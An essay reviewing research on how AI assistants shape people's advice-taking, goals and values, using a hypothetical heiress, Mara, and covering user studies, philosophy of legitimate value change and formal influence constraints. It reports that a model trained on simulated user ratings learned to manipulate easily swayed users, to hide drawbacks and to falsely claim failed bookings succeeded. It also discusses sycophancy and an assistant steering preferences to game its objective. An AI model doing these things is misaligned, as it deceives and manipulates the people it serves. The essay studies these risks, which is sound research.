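Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether people act on a chatbot's advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Their 2,302 participants were a representative sample of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the first group said they had followed its advice.

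In the hobby group, 59.5 percent also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the difference of about 16 points between the groups is a better measure of what the personal conversations added. When the chatbot had personal information about participants, the share who reported following its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. All these figures are self-reported, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

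People did not seem to be more careful when more was at stake. Over 60 percent reported following advice that a language model had classified as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. They were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that the chatbot did more than confirm existing plans. But these are correlations, and people may have steered the conversations towards advice they were willing to take.

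The advice had no lasting benefit for well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the groups no longer differed at the follow-up. The trial measured what people did, which can change without any change in their goals. For example, a person who takes up running on a chatbot's suggestion may have wanted to be healthier for years.

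Mara would also talk to her assistant many times. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model every day for five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that remembered earlier conversations, one that had information from a questionnaire, or one with no personal information. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close people found the model more than personalisation did. The conversations could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other humans for advice. If something similar happened to Mara, she might rely less on her sister and colleagues, who know her well enough to notice when a plan does not sound like her.

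### Career plans

Many young adults are still working out what they want to do, so trials of career advice come closer to Mara's position. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) examine a career advice trial that several of them had run. Participants spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking with GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions in an online form. The trial began with 165 students and continued with a national US sample, of whom 224 completed it.

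In the larger sample, people who had talked to the chatbot were afterwards less committed to their career plans, slightly more doubtful about them and more flexible than those who had used the form. A month later, they were also exploring a wider range of careers. The differences were small (standardised effects between 0.04 and 0.13), and the largest was in how broadly people explored. This is a rather disappointing result for a programme meant to help people settle on a career, but someone who has just received ten billion dollars might need a month of considering more options.

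Nepal and colleagues read all 17,930 turns of the conversations, with the help of language models they had checked against human readers, to find out what caused the difference. The chatbot was instructed not to overdo praise, but it praised people in half of its turns. The amount of praise did not predict any of the outcomes, but how often the chatbot asked someone to decide did predict doubt. The form asked for each decision once and accepted any answer, whereas the chatbot often asked again when people hesitated. About one request in seven came after the person had already declined to choose, and these requests produced the weakest commitments.

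This finding is a single correlation from 32 tests on 107 people. The chatbot may have made more requests of indecisive people, who may have felt more doubt anyway. But the proposed explanation fits Mara's "a hospital, I suppose", which is the sort of answer people give when someone keeps asking.

Two other trials found that a chatbot was not clearly better than a written exercise. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared three groups, with 517 participants in all. One group had an AI career coach, another had a written questionnaire on similar topics, and the third had no help. After two weeks, the group with the coach reported more progress towards their goals than the group without help, by 0.33 standard deviations, but not significantly more than the questionnaire group. The coach made people feel more accountable to someone. The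 study also tested whether the coach helped by leading people to goals that better suited their interests and values, and found no evidence that it did.

In *Letters from Future Self* (2025), 36 young adults spent a week exchanging letters or messages with an imagined future self. They found the exercise more engaging when a language model played the future self than when they wrote both sides themselves, but their ideas about their careers and their orientation towards the future developed about as much either way. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

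### Conversations outside the laboratory

Researchers choose the topic in a trial, but most people choose their own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used a language model to look for signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, values that were not really their own, or actions that went against their values. They call this disempowerment potential and divide it into three kinds:

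- **Reality distortion potential.** The chatbot may give people a false picture of the world, for example by confirming that strangers are plotting against them. Severe cases made up 0.076 percent of conversations.
- **Value judgement distortion potential.** People hand their moral judgements over to the chatbot, for example by asking it whether they are a good person. Severe cases were rarer but still exceeded one in 10,000.
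- **Action distortion potential.** People let the chatbot make decisions that depend on their values or write messages that they send word for word. Severe cases again exceeded one in 10,000.

Moderate cases were much more common, especially in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. People usually asked for a verdict or a script, and the chatbot supplied one.

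Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. They found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. In some of the latter, people had sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. One wrote, "it wasn't me." The researchers found no case in this sample where someone's value judgements had become distorted. They could detect a case only if the person recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, so the true rates are probably higher.

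The method would also work poorly for unformed goals. It classifies a value judgement as distorted when the judgement departs from the person's own values. Mara has no view yet on how to divide the fund between health care and the arts. A chatbot could give her one without contradicting anything she already believed, and she might never feel the regret the researchers looked for.

### What training on user feedback produces

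Developers can train chatbots on user ratings such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. People who showed signs of having acted against their values gave ratings well below average, often because they expressed regret, but people who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. A rating at the end of a conversation can therefore miss harm that the person has not yet noticed.

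*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was repeatedly trained on ratings from simulated users. The model behaved well in most situations at first, but within a few rounds it encouraged simulated therapy patients to use drugs if they wanted approval for it, and told customers that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2 percent of the simulated patients were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and manipulated them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

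One group of simulated users had no firm preference and asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The language model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. This resembles the influence incentive from the formal models, because the language model got higher ratings by changing what users did before they rated it. Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up is unrealistic. Since other language models played the users, the experiment is evidence about the effects of training, not about how easily real people would give in.

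Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests could have missed the problem.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later paper on a chatbot in public use, reports a milder version of the same problem. Models trained to predict users' thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common, and often gave it to the final, concrete answer rather than to an early clarifying question. A chatbot trained to earn such ratings would learn to ask fewer questions and give longer answers. It could respond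 to a remark from Mara with a detailed plan for a hospital when it needed to ask her a question. The developers tried training directly on the predictions in one experiment, and after it failed they used them only as an additional score when choosing between replies.

Other ways of using human preferences seem less harmful. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Developers had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and had the model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. Its choices did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The model had not learned users' apparent liking for such replies, but it did little to prevent them.

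Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests for a total of nine comparisons. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

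Much of the flattery in advice came from an earlier stage than preference training, in which models learn to imitate example answers to instructions. On a test of how models respond to personal dilemmas and requests for advice, the score of one model, SmolLM3, rose from 41 to 77 percent at that stage and then fell slightly during preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a remedy that keeps preference training from making a model more sycophantic than it was when that training began, so the remedy would leave in place any sycophancy the model had already learned.

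The findings of Yang and colleagues are compatible with those of Williams and colleagues, because the models were trained differently. Williams and colleagues' model kept learning from the reactions of the users it was talking to. Yang and colleagues' open models learned from comparisons of answers, which gave them no comparable opportunity to learn which users were easy to influence. An assistant that kept training on Mara's reactions would be closer to the model in Williams and colleagues' study.

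### People whose options have just widened

The participants in these studies had ordinary means, and most of the questions they faced were familiar. None of the studies set out to examine people who had suddenly gained a great deal of money, time or power. Several of the trials used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their results are only a rough guide to the effects of an assistant that can carry out almost any lawful project. The longest follow-up was about a month, too short to show how a goal develops over years.

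Sharma and colleagues provide one indirect clue. They found higher rates of disempowerment potential in conversations with vulnerable users, whom they defined as people in distress or going through a major disruption in their lives. Mara's life has been disrupted, but most of the people in that group had troubles such as illness, isolation or debt, and a fortune may affect people very differently. She can also afford independent advisers, whom a lonely person in a crisis may not have.

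The career trials are the best available comparison, because some of their participants had open choices and the researchers measured commitment as well as action. Another trial may add to this evidence: the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record their experiments in advance, lists a randomised study of how generative AI affects college students' career decisions, with an end date in March 2026. Its students may be as undecided as Mara, but a student who picks the wrong first job can usually change it within a year or two, with little harm to anyone else.

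## Which changes of goal are acceptable

Suppose that two years after receiving the fund, Mara cares more about protecting wilderness, which she had hardly thought about before, than about anything else the fund could pay for. The change looks like a mistake when judged by her old goals, because forests now get money that could have built hospitals, but it looks like progress when judged by her new ones. Almost any deep change would fail the first test and pass the second, so neither test can tell good changes from bad ones. The assistant's designers could judge the change by their own opinion of wilderness, but they would then be choosing her goals for her.

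Many writers therefore ask how the change came about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts manipulation as a harm in itself, because it subverts a person's deliberation, and counts any bad results as a separate harm. If the assistant tricked Mara into paying for vaccines, it would have wronged her even if the vaccines saved thousands of lives, though other considerations might outweigh that wrong. Judging the process is also more practical, because developers can watch for manipulative behaviour before they release a system, whereas the results of Mara's choices may take decades to appear.

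But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. Before judging the process that changes a goal, a designer needs an account of what makes such a process acceptable.

### Three people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann's *Premise one* (2023), the first essay in the series *The Value Change Problem*, argues that human values are malleable. In later essays, she asks when a change of values is legitimate. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. She compares three people who all end up loving jazz.

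Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and gradually comes to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed with it.

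All three now love the same music, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case cannot lie in the new value. Ammann proposes that a change is legitimate to the degree that the person determined it herself and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have gone freely to her first meeting, but the cult then wore down her ability to leave. Finley falls in between. Nobody coerced them, but they never set out to learn about jazz, the company's pursuit of profit shaped what they saw, and recommendation systems can encourage compulsive viewing.

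Mara could come to want a hospital much as Finley came to love jazz. If the assistant answered her "a hospital, I suppose" with twenty attractive replies about hospitals, she could change the subject after any of them, but only if she noticed what was happening. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes a similar problem with AI tools that support professional decisions. A radiologist can see when a patient has moved during a scan and knows not to trust the image. Users of AI tools seldom get such a warning, so they don't know when to question the tool. Mara's freedom to change the subject would likewise be worth less if nothing prompted her to use it.

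### Pills, bridges and borrowed values

Critics of this account have tested it on harder cases, several of which involve drugs. A rule against any change made by physically altering the brain would cover brain injuries and heroin, but it would also cover antidepressants, which can change what someone values and which few people would want to ban. Requiring that the person take the drug voluntarily may not be enough either. A patient might freely take an antidepressant and have a rare reaction that changes her in a way she didn't choose and nobody predicted, and she may be unable to reverse it.

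In another case, someone offers a peaceful man a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him 1 percent more like a mass murderer. One pill may seem worth it, but each pill also makes him a little more willing to take the next, so he could become someone he would never have agreed to become. He consents each time and could stop at any point, so the change appears to pass Ammann's test. He could sign a contract at the start that limits him to five pills, but it would work by taking away his later self's power to redirect the process.

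Mara might hand decisions to her assistant just as gradually, first the choice of architects, then the budgets, then the choice of projects. We could test for this by asking whether she would have agreed to the whole path at the start. That would catch some of these cases, but it could also reject changes like Daniel's because they conflict with a person's old goals. Ammann accepts that self-determination is an incomplete test that leaves some cases unclear, and she plans to examine parenting and education, where adults shape children's values.

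Another objection is that the test rules out some good changes. Crossing a hanging bridge may be worthwhile even if stopping halfway would be dangerous. Similarly, a person might approve of a change both now and after full reflection, even though she could not interrupt it once it had begun. Ammann finds this argument appealing but doubts that anyone knows what a person would approve of after full reflection, or that there is a single answer. She accepts as a drawback that her test would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out, but she thinks giving up the test would risk much worse.

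People also absorb values from new friends and colleagues without deciding to. One critic finds this mostly harmless, but another points out that much of it has served powerful people, as when leaders stir up nationalism or employers teach their staff to prize career success. Ammann agrees with the second critic and adds that nobody can judge such changes from outside their own time and culture. Mara did not freely choose all the values she had before the fund arrived, so an assistant that protected them from every new influence would be preserving the effects of earlier ones.

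The most basic objection is that ultimate values should not change at all. On this view, people want to keep the things they value for their own sake, and only changes to the means are acceptable. This fits Mara's night shifts well, since she wanted to drop them for the sake of something else. It helps less with wilderness, unless she already has a deeper value that settles how much forests matter.

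### Changes that an assistant could prevent

An assistant could also do harm by keeping Mara as she is. *The Value Change Problem* holds that AI systems should "neither cause value change illegitimately, nor forestall legitimate cases". Ammann argues that people have an interest in being free to develop new values, and that a society that kept them from taking up new pursuits would be authoritarian. People have often been wrong about what matters, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

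She uses an idea called value collapse to explain how an assistant might block such changes. People's values affect what they pay attention to. When people turn a value into an explicit measure, their attention narrows to what the measure covers. Students and teachers who work towards grade averages, for example, may pay less attention to curiosity or wisdom. People can normally improve a bad measure when they notice what it leaves out, but the measure makes them less likely to notice.

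AI systems could strengthen this effect by pursuing explicit measures more thoroughly than people do. Someone who reads job applications may realise from an unusual one that the company needs a skill nobody had listed, while a program that scores applications against the existing list will pass over that candidate. Suppose Mara's assistant ranks every proposal by lives saved per dollar because she once said that saving lives mattered. The wilderness projects would always come last, and after a year she might have stopped reading that far down.

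This argument rests on examples, and Ammann does not claim that explicit measures always narrow people's attention. Such measures are also useful. Without grades, it would be hard to compare a student's work in mathematics with her work in history, and Mara also needs some way to compare projects. The danger is greatest if the assistant treats her first measure as final and shows her only what scores well on it.

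### Learning to value something

Daniel spent weeks listening to jazz before he cared about it, so his listening is hard to explain by what he wanted at the time. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) uses "aspiration" for the work people do to acquire a value they do not yet fully grasp. She defends aspiration against a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson.

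If Mara's concern for wilderness follows from values she already has, perhaps because clean rivers prevent disease, she has only found a new way to pursue those values. If it does not follow from them, it came to her by chance or through someone else's influence. Either way, she has not given herself a new value.

Callard answers that people can partly grasp a value and sense that there is more to it. Two students might listen to the same symphony for a music class. One wants only a good grade. The other also hopes to learn to love the music, though she may have to pinch herself to stay awake, and she would turn down any shortcut to the grade that did not help with that. Callard calls her reason for listening *proleptic*, meaning that it anticipates a value she cannot yet fully see. Part of that reason, such as the grade, appeals to her as she is now, but only the person she is trying to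 become will fully understand the rest.

On this account, the later music lover sets the standard for the student's efforts, although she does not yet exist. The student's present desires cause her to listen, but whether she is listening well depends on what a music lover would hear. Callard (2016) concludes in *Proleptic Reasons* that even careful reasoning from a person's current desires cannot identify such reasons. If so, an assistant could know everything Mara wants today and still be unable to work out what she has reason to learn to care about.

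Callard contrasts aspiration with the story of a banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager and finally went to clown school. He had to resist his parents and colleagues, but he already knew what he wanted. Standard methods for learning preferences suit principals like him. For someone like Mara, Callard's comparison of two kinds of help is more useful. An aspirant cannot leave her understanding of a value to a mentor, as a patient who wants to be cured can leave medical knowledge to her doctor, because acquiring that understanding is her goal. She relies on the mentor less and less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle. An assistant that chose excellent forests for Mara every year, while she understood no more about them than at the start, would be treating her like a patient.

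Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that any of this requires a special kind of reason. He once hated running but liked being outdoors, clearing his head and meeting a challenge. As he kept running, it became easier, he noticed new things to enjoy in it, and he eventually loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and they grew stronger. He adds that people can rarely say exactly what they hope to get from anything they do.

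The disagreement affects how much an assistant could work out by itself. If Katsafanas is right, ordinary facts about Mara, such as her love of long walks, might already give her enough reason to spend a month with forest rangers, and the assistant could find those facts. If Callard is right, the assistant would also have to take seriously an interest that Mara can't yet justify. Either way, going would be reasonable. Katsafanas also observes that Callard's aspirants all have people to imitate. Mara can find many people who love wilderness, but very few who know how to spend ten billion dollars on it well.

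Callard allows that an accident, such as a striking first concert, can start the process. An assistant could therefore prompt the initial interest without making the whole change illegitimate. If Finley had gone on from the videos to study the music and question whether it was worth the time, the later stages would have looked much more like Daniel's.

### Three questions about a decision

To use any of these ideas, a designer needs something to check. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) warns that "surface consent" is no evidence of autonomy, because warmth, framing and gentle repetition can make someone else's choice feel like one's own. It asks three questions about how a decision came about:

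- Were there genuine alternatives?
- Were the person's reasons her own?
- Could she have disagreed?

Suppose Mara approves the hospital after those twenty replies. She could afford thousands of other projects, but if the assistant has drawn up plans only for the hospital, the rest may not be real alternatives. If all her reasons repeat phrases from the assistant's replies, they may not be her own. And if the assistant asks again each time she hesitates, disagreeing becomes tiring. The first and third problems are fairly easy to check for in a record of the conversations. The second is harder, because people legitimately learn many of their reasons from others.

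Sharma and colleagues used a related test when they classified conversations with Claude. They counted it as one sign of distorted value judgement when a user adopted the chatbot's confident moral verdicts "without critical engagement". This test would detect a problem if Mara simply accepted that health care matters more than art, but it might miss one if she argued at length and heard only the considerations that the assistant had selected.

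Philosophers also disagree about whether an unnoticed change of values is a problem when nobody has manipulated the person. One critic, Aboodi, argues that it is not, and that the worry about authenticity is specific to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) reply in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* that such a change can alienate people from their own identity, whatever caused it. They are especially concerned about people outside those societies, because language models tend to reflect American values. Their reply is strongest for people whose identity already includes a view on the matter. Mara has no view on how to divide the fund, so she could develop a new goal that doesn't conflict with anything she sees as part of her identity.

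### A model with limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran try to turn judgements like these into mathematical constraints. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, describes a person's interaction with an AI system at each time t with five variables:

- xₜ is the state of the world, such as where the money is and which buildings exist.
- θₜ is the person's preferences, in all their layers from momentary wants to abstract values. Unlike the θ of a DR-MDP, it leaves out her beliefs.
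- bₜ is what she believes about the world, such as what a hospital costs.
- aₜ is what the assistant does, such as ordering a land survey.
- mₜ is the structure of the interaction, such as the order in which a screen lists the options.

The first three develop together according to

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

The assistant's policy determines aₜ, while designers and institutions determine mₜ. If Mara's budget grows because a template always lists the largest hospital first, in the model the effect comes from mₜ, and the designers are responsible for it.

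A trajectory τ is the sequence of these variables from time 0 to time T. Kanwal and Tran write R*(τ) for the person's true well-being over τ, which includes how well her life goes and how far it satisfies her preferences. Nobody can observe R*, so the assistant maximises an estimate of it. It may choose only policies that satisfy constraints on how it changes the person along the way.

### Inner coherence

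The first constraint limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. Let D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) measure how much the layers disagree at time t, where sₜ stands for the world and her beliefs about it. The constraint is

J_coh(τ) = Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

where γ, between 0 and 1, can give later conflicts less weight, and ε_coh is the amount of conflict that the designers will tolerate.

The constraint can be useful. Mara might agree to chair a foundation because she wants to help patients, then find that meetings keep her away from them. An assistant that noticed the conflict could help her find a role that served her original aim.

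It works less well for goals that have not formed. Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities that each layer would give to each action. With two layers, it runs from 0 bits for complete agreement to 1 bit for complete opposition. Suppose Mara's identity layer gives all its weight to working with patients, while her values layer is undecided and splits its weight equally between that and running a foundation. The divergence is about 0.31 bits, although she has no actual conflict. It would be 0 if both layers were undecided in the same way, or if the assistant had turned her into someone who only wanted to collect art.

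A strict limit would also discourage aspiration. Callard describes an aspirant as torn between the outlook she is leaving and the one she is trying to acquire. If learning to care about wilderness came to 0.31 bits a month for Mara over a year, the total with γ = 1 would be about 3.7, and a tolerance of 3 would rule it out. Elsa, by contrast, might have no conflict left once the cult had finished with her.

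### Reflective endorsement

The second constraint asks whether the person will approve of the trajectory when she looks back on it:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl

θ_T is Mara's preferences at the end. D_refl is high if she would then prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and low if she would leave things as they were. The constraint protects her from choices that please her briefly but that she regrets for years.

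But as with final reward, the assistant can do well by shaping the person who looks back. Let D_refl be the number of points that the final Mara thinks the best available revision would have added. If the assistant has led her to care about rural clinics, she may rate the result at 50 and think that better recruitment would have made it 65, so D_refl is 15. If it has turned her into an art collector, she may rate her collection at 95 and see nothing to improve, so D_refl is 0. With a tolerance of 10, the art collection passes and the clinics fail. Elsa would also pass if she were still under the cult's influence at time T.

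Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require approval over a period of time. That would help against slow manipulation, because Mara could object partway through, but not if the assistant had changed her before the period began.

Callard also measures a person's efforts by the standards of a later self, but her aspirant is already trying to become that self and does much of the work of changing. Her account is therefore less open to the same trick than it might seem. Daniel and Elsa would express the same approval on a questionnaire at time T, so we would also need a record of how each of them came to approve.

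### Bounded influence

The third constraint limits how far the assistant may move a person's preferences. It compares the assistant's policy π with a reference policy π₀:

Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where d is a measure of distance and E_π[θₜ] is the average of the preferences she might have at time t under π. A policy must satisfy two limits:

Σ Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) ≤ B, and Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) ≤ δ_max for every t

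B is a total budget for influence, and δ_max is meant to limit its speed.

The result depends heavily on the baseline, π₀. Suppose Mara's preferences are the shares of her concern that go to health care, wilderness and the arts, and d is the sum of the absolute differences between shares. After a month with the assistant, her shares are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). With a silent assistant, they would have been (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a distance of 0.4. With a human adviser who also liked to mention forests, they would have been (0.45, 0.35, 0.2), a distance of 0.1. If δ_max is 0.2, the month of conversations breaks the limit when π₀ is the silent assistant but not when it is the human adviser.

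Oddly, the budget also counts a lasting change again each month, because the sum includes the distance from the baseline at every step. If Mara stayed 0.1 away from the baseline, she would use up a budget of 1 in ten months, even if the assistant never mentioned wilderness again. For the same reason, δ_max as written limits how far she can ever be from the baseline, as well as how fast she can move away.

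Averages cause a more serious problem for someone undecided. Suppose that without the assistant, Mara would stay evenly divided between wilderness and the arts, at (0.5, 0.5). An assistant could toss a coin to decide which one to make her a fanatic for. Half the time she would end at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), so the average would still be (0.5, 0.5) and Δ_θ would be 0. The assistant would have decided her life's purpose without using any of its budget. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the full range of probabilities, which would reveal the difference.

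Kanwal and Tran admit that even a well-measured baseline can preserve harm, such as the effects of discrimination on what a person wants, and that protecting her agency may then require intervention. If Mara lost interest in leading anything only because nobody offered her the chance, a tight budget would help keep her uninterested. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers must decide which changes count as improvements before they can get an answer from the model. Judging the process was supposed to make that decision unnecessary, but hard cases still require it.

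### Epistemic integrity

The fourth constraint concerns beliefs that affect preferences. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier finding that students' preferences about education can rest on mistaken popular theories, and that correcting the mistakes changes the preferences. They therefore require that the assistant should not be expected to make such beliefs less accurate:

E[ℰ(bₜ₊₁⁽ʲ⁾)] ≤ ℰ(bₜ⁽ʲ⁾) for every belief b⁽ʲ⁾ that affects her preferences

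where ℰ measures error. For forecasts, they suggest the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the probability someone gives and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not). Suppose Mara thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a new hospital could open within three years, but in fact it could not. Her error is 0.8², or 0.64. If the assistant explains how long planning takes and she lowers her estimate to 40 percent, the error falls to 0.16. If it shows her an attractive drawing and she raises her estimate to 90 percent, the error rises to 0.81, which the constraint is meant to prevent.

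This constraint is the easiest of the four to apply to Mara, because many of her beliefs about costs and delays can be correct or incorrect, unlike her goals. It would stop the assistant from persuading her with false claims, but it would allow the assistant to tell her fifty true things about hospitals and nothing about forests. It also covers only factual errors, so it doesn't help determine how much forests matter.

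Correcting a false belief can also conflict with the limit on influence. Suppose Mara wants a hospital in her home town mainly because she believes the old one has closed. If the assistant tells her it is still open, her preference may disappear within a minute, which could exceed δ_max. The fourth constraint forbids making her beliefs worse but doesn't require the assistant to correct them, so the assistant could satisfy both constraints by letting her go on believing the hospital has closed.

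## Keeping options open until goals have formed

Limits on influence restrict what the assistant may do to Mara's goals, but they don't settle what it should do with ten billion dollars while she has few goals to serve. One proposal is that it should protect her ability to choose later. If she might come to care most about health care, wilderness or music, the assistant should avoid ruling any of them out, and it would not have to guess which she will pick.

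Option value is economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open until the person choosing knows more about the world or about her own tastes. An oil company that waits to see the price of oil before it drills learns about the world. Mara could also learn about the world by waiting, but she mainly needs time to find out what she likes.

### Two projects and two possible tastes

The economist David Kreps worked out what it means to value a choice in this way. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who choose between menus, knowing that they will later pick one item from the menu they took. Someone who is sure she will want fish gains nothing from a menu that also offers steak. Someone who is unsure may prefer the menu with both dishes to either dish alone. Kreps proves that if a person's choices between menus meet certain conditions,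 she acts as if she were uncertain about her future tastes and gave each menu M the value

V(M) = Σₛ p(s) · max U(x, s), where x ranges over the items in M

Here s is a taste she might have, p(s) is its probability, and U(x, s) is what item x would be worth to her if she had that taste. She finds the best item on the menu for each taste, then averages the values of those items, weighted by p(s).

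Suppose Mara can build a hospital or protect a forest, and she is equally likely to end up caring most about health care or about wilderness. Each project is worth 10 if it matches what she comes to care about most and 2 if it doesn't.

| | If she comes to love health care | If she comes to love wilderness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the hospital now | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Protect the forest now | 2 | 10 | 6 |
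| Keep both open | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The option value is the difference between 10 and 6, so she should wait if waiting costs less than 4.

This value shrinks as her tastes become clearer. If the chance that she will love health care is 90 percent, building the hospital now is worth 9.2, and waiting adds only 0.8. The value also shrinks if she may learn nothing by waiting. If her taste has only an even chance of forming within the year, and she would otherwise have to choose blindly at the end of it, waiting is worth 8 and adds 2.

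Mara could not list all the tastes she might acquire, but the theory does not require her to. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini report in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, where a person allows for possibilities she cannot name. Even if Mara only feels that it is too early to choose, her choices between menus could still fit the formula.

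From Mara's choices alone, the assistant could not tell whether she was allowing for a more likely but weaker taste for wilderness or a less likely but stronger one. A taste with a probability of one half that makes the forest worth 10 adds 5 to the value of a menu, and so does a taste with a probability of one quarter that makes it worth 20. With a richer set of choices, Dekel and colleagues can at least identify which future preferences a person is allowing for.

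### When the assistant can change the odds

Kreps's formula assumes that the probability of each taste is outside the assistant's control. Mara's assistant can change these probabilities, so the formula no longer protects her.

Suppose waiting lowers the score by 3. Waiting then scores 7 and choosing now scores 6, so the assistant should wait. But if it could spend an afternoon making Mara certain to love hospitals, building one right away would score 10. An assistant that maximised the formula would persuade her and start building. The formula has no penalty for this, because it scores each outcome by whichever taste she ends up with, as real-time and final reward also do.

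The problem remains even if waiting loses nothing and the assistant keeps both projects available. Suppose the best hospital project is worth 10 to Mara if she comes to love hospitals, but the best forest is worth only 7 if she comes to love wilderness. If the two are equally likely, keeping both available is worth 8.5 on average. If she is sure to love hospitals, it is worth 10. The assistant would therefore gain by steering her towards hospitals, even though it had closed off neither project.

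A designer could remove the gain from steering by fixing the probabilities at the values they would have had without the assistant. That requires an inaction baseline, and there are several reasonable versions of what Mara would have become on her own. Another approach is to measure her options without referring to her tastes.

### Measuring how much a person controls

Empowerment is a measure of how strongly a person's actions can affect which future states come about. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give their definition, which in simplified notation is

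empowerment = max I(a; s′), over all ways of choosing a

where a is a series of actions and s′ is the state of the world when they are finished. I(a; s′) is the mutual information between the two, which measures how much an observer who learns what the person did also learns about the result. It equals H(s′) − H(s′ | a), the observer's uncertainty about the result before learning the actions minus the uncertainty left afterwards, in bits.

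Suppose Mara has four buttons, each of which reliably starts a different project. If she presses them equally often, an observer who has not seen her choice has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the project. Seeing her choice removes that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the buttons started the same project, her empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If every button started a project at random, it would be 0, no matter how many projects there were.

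Two buttons that always work give Mara 1 bit of empowerment, but if each started the wrong project one time in ten, they would give only about 0.53 bits. An assistant can therefore empower her by making sure her instructions have the effects she expects, as well as by giving her more options.

Her tastes do not appear in the definition, so the assistant cannot raise the score by making her easier to please. The definition also takes the maximum over everything she could do, so her empowerment is still 2 bits even if she presses no buttons for a year.

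### Assistants trained without a goal to infer

The maximum is hard to compute outside very simple settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with "effective empowerment", the mutual information between what a person does now and what happens later, given how she actually behaves. The assistant maximises the sum of this quantity over time, giving less weight to later values.

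They tested it in a puzzle where the assistant moves blocks out of someone's way, and in the cooking game *Overcooked*. With two blocks, their assistant did about as well as an older one that estimated empowerment by simulating random moves. With more blocks, the older assistant did worse than one that acted at random, while theirs did far better than both. In *Overcooked*, they also compared it with an assistant that tried to infer the cook's reward function. The average scores in three kitchens were:

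| Kitchen | Assistant that empowers | Assistant that infers the reward | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
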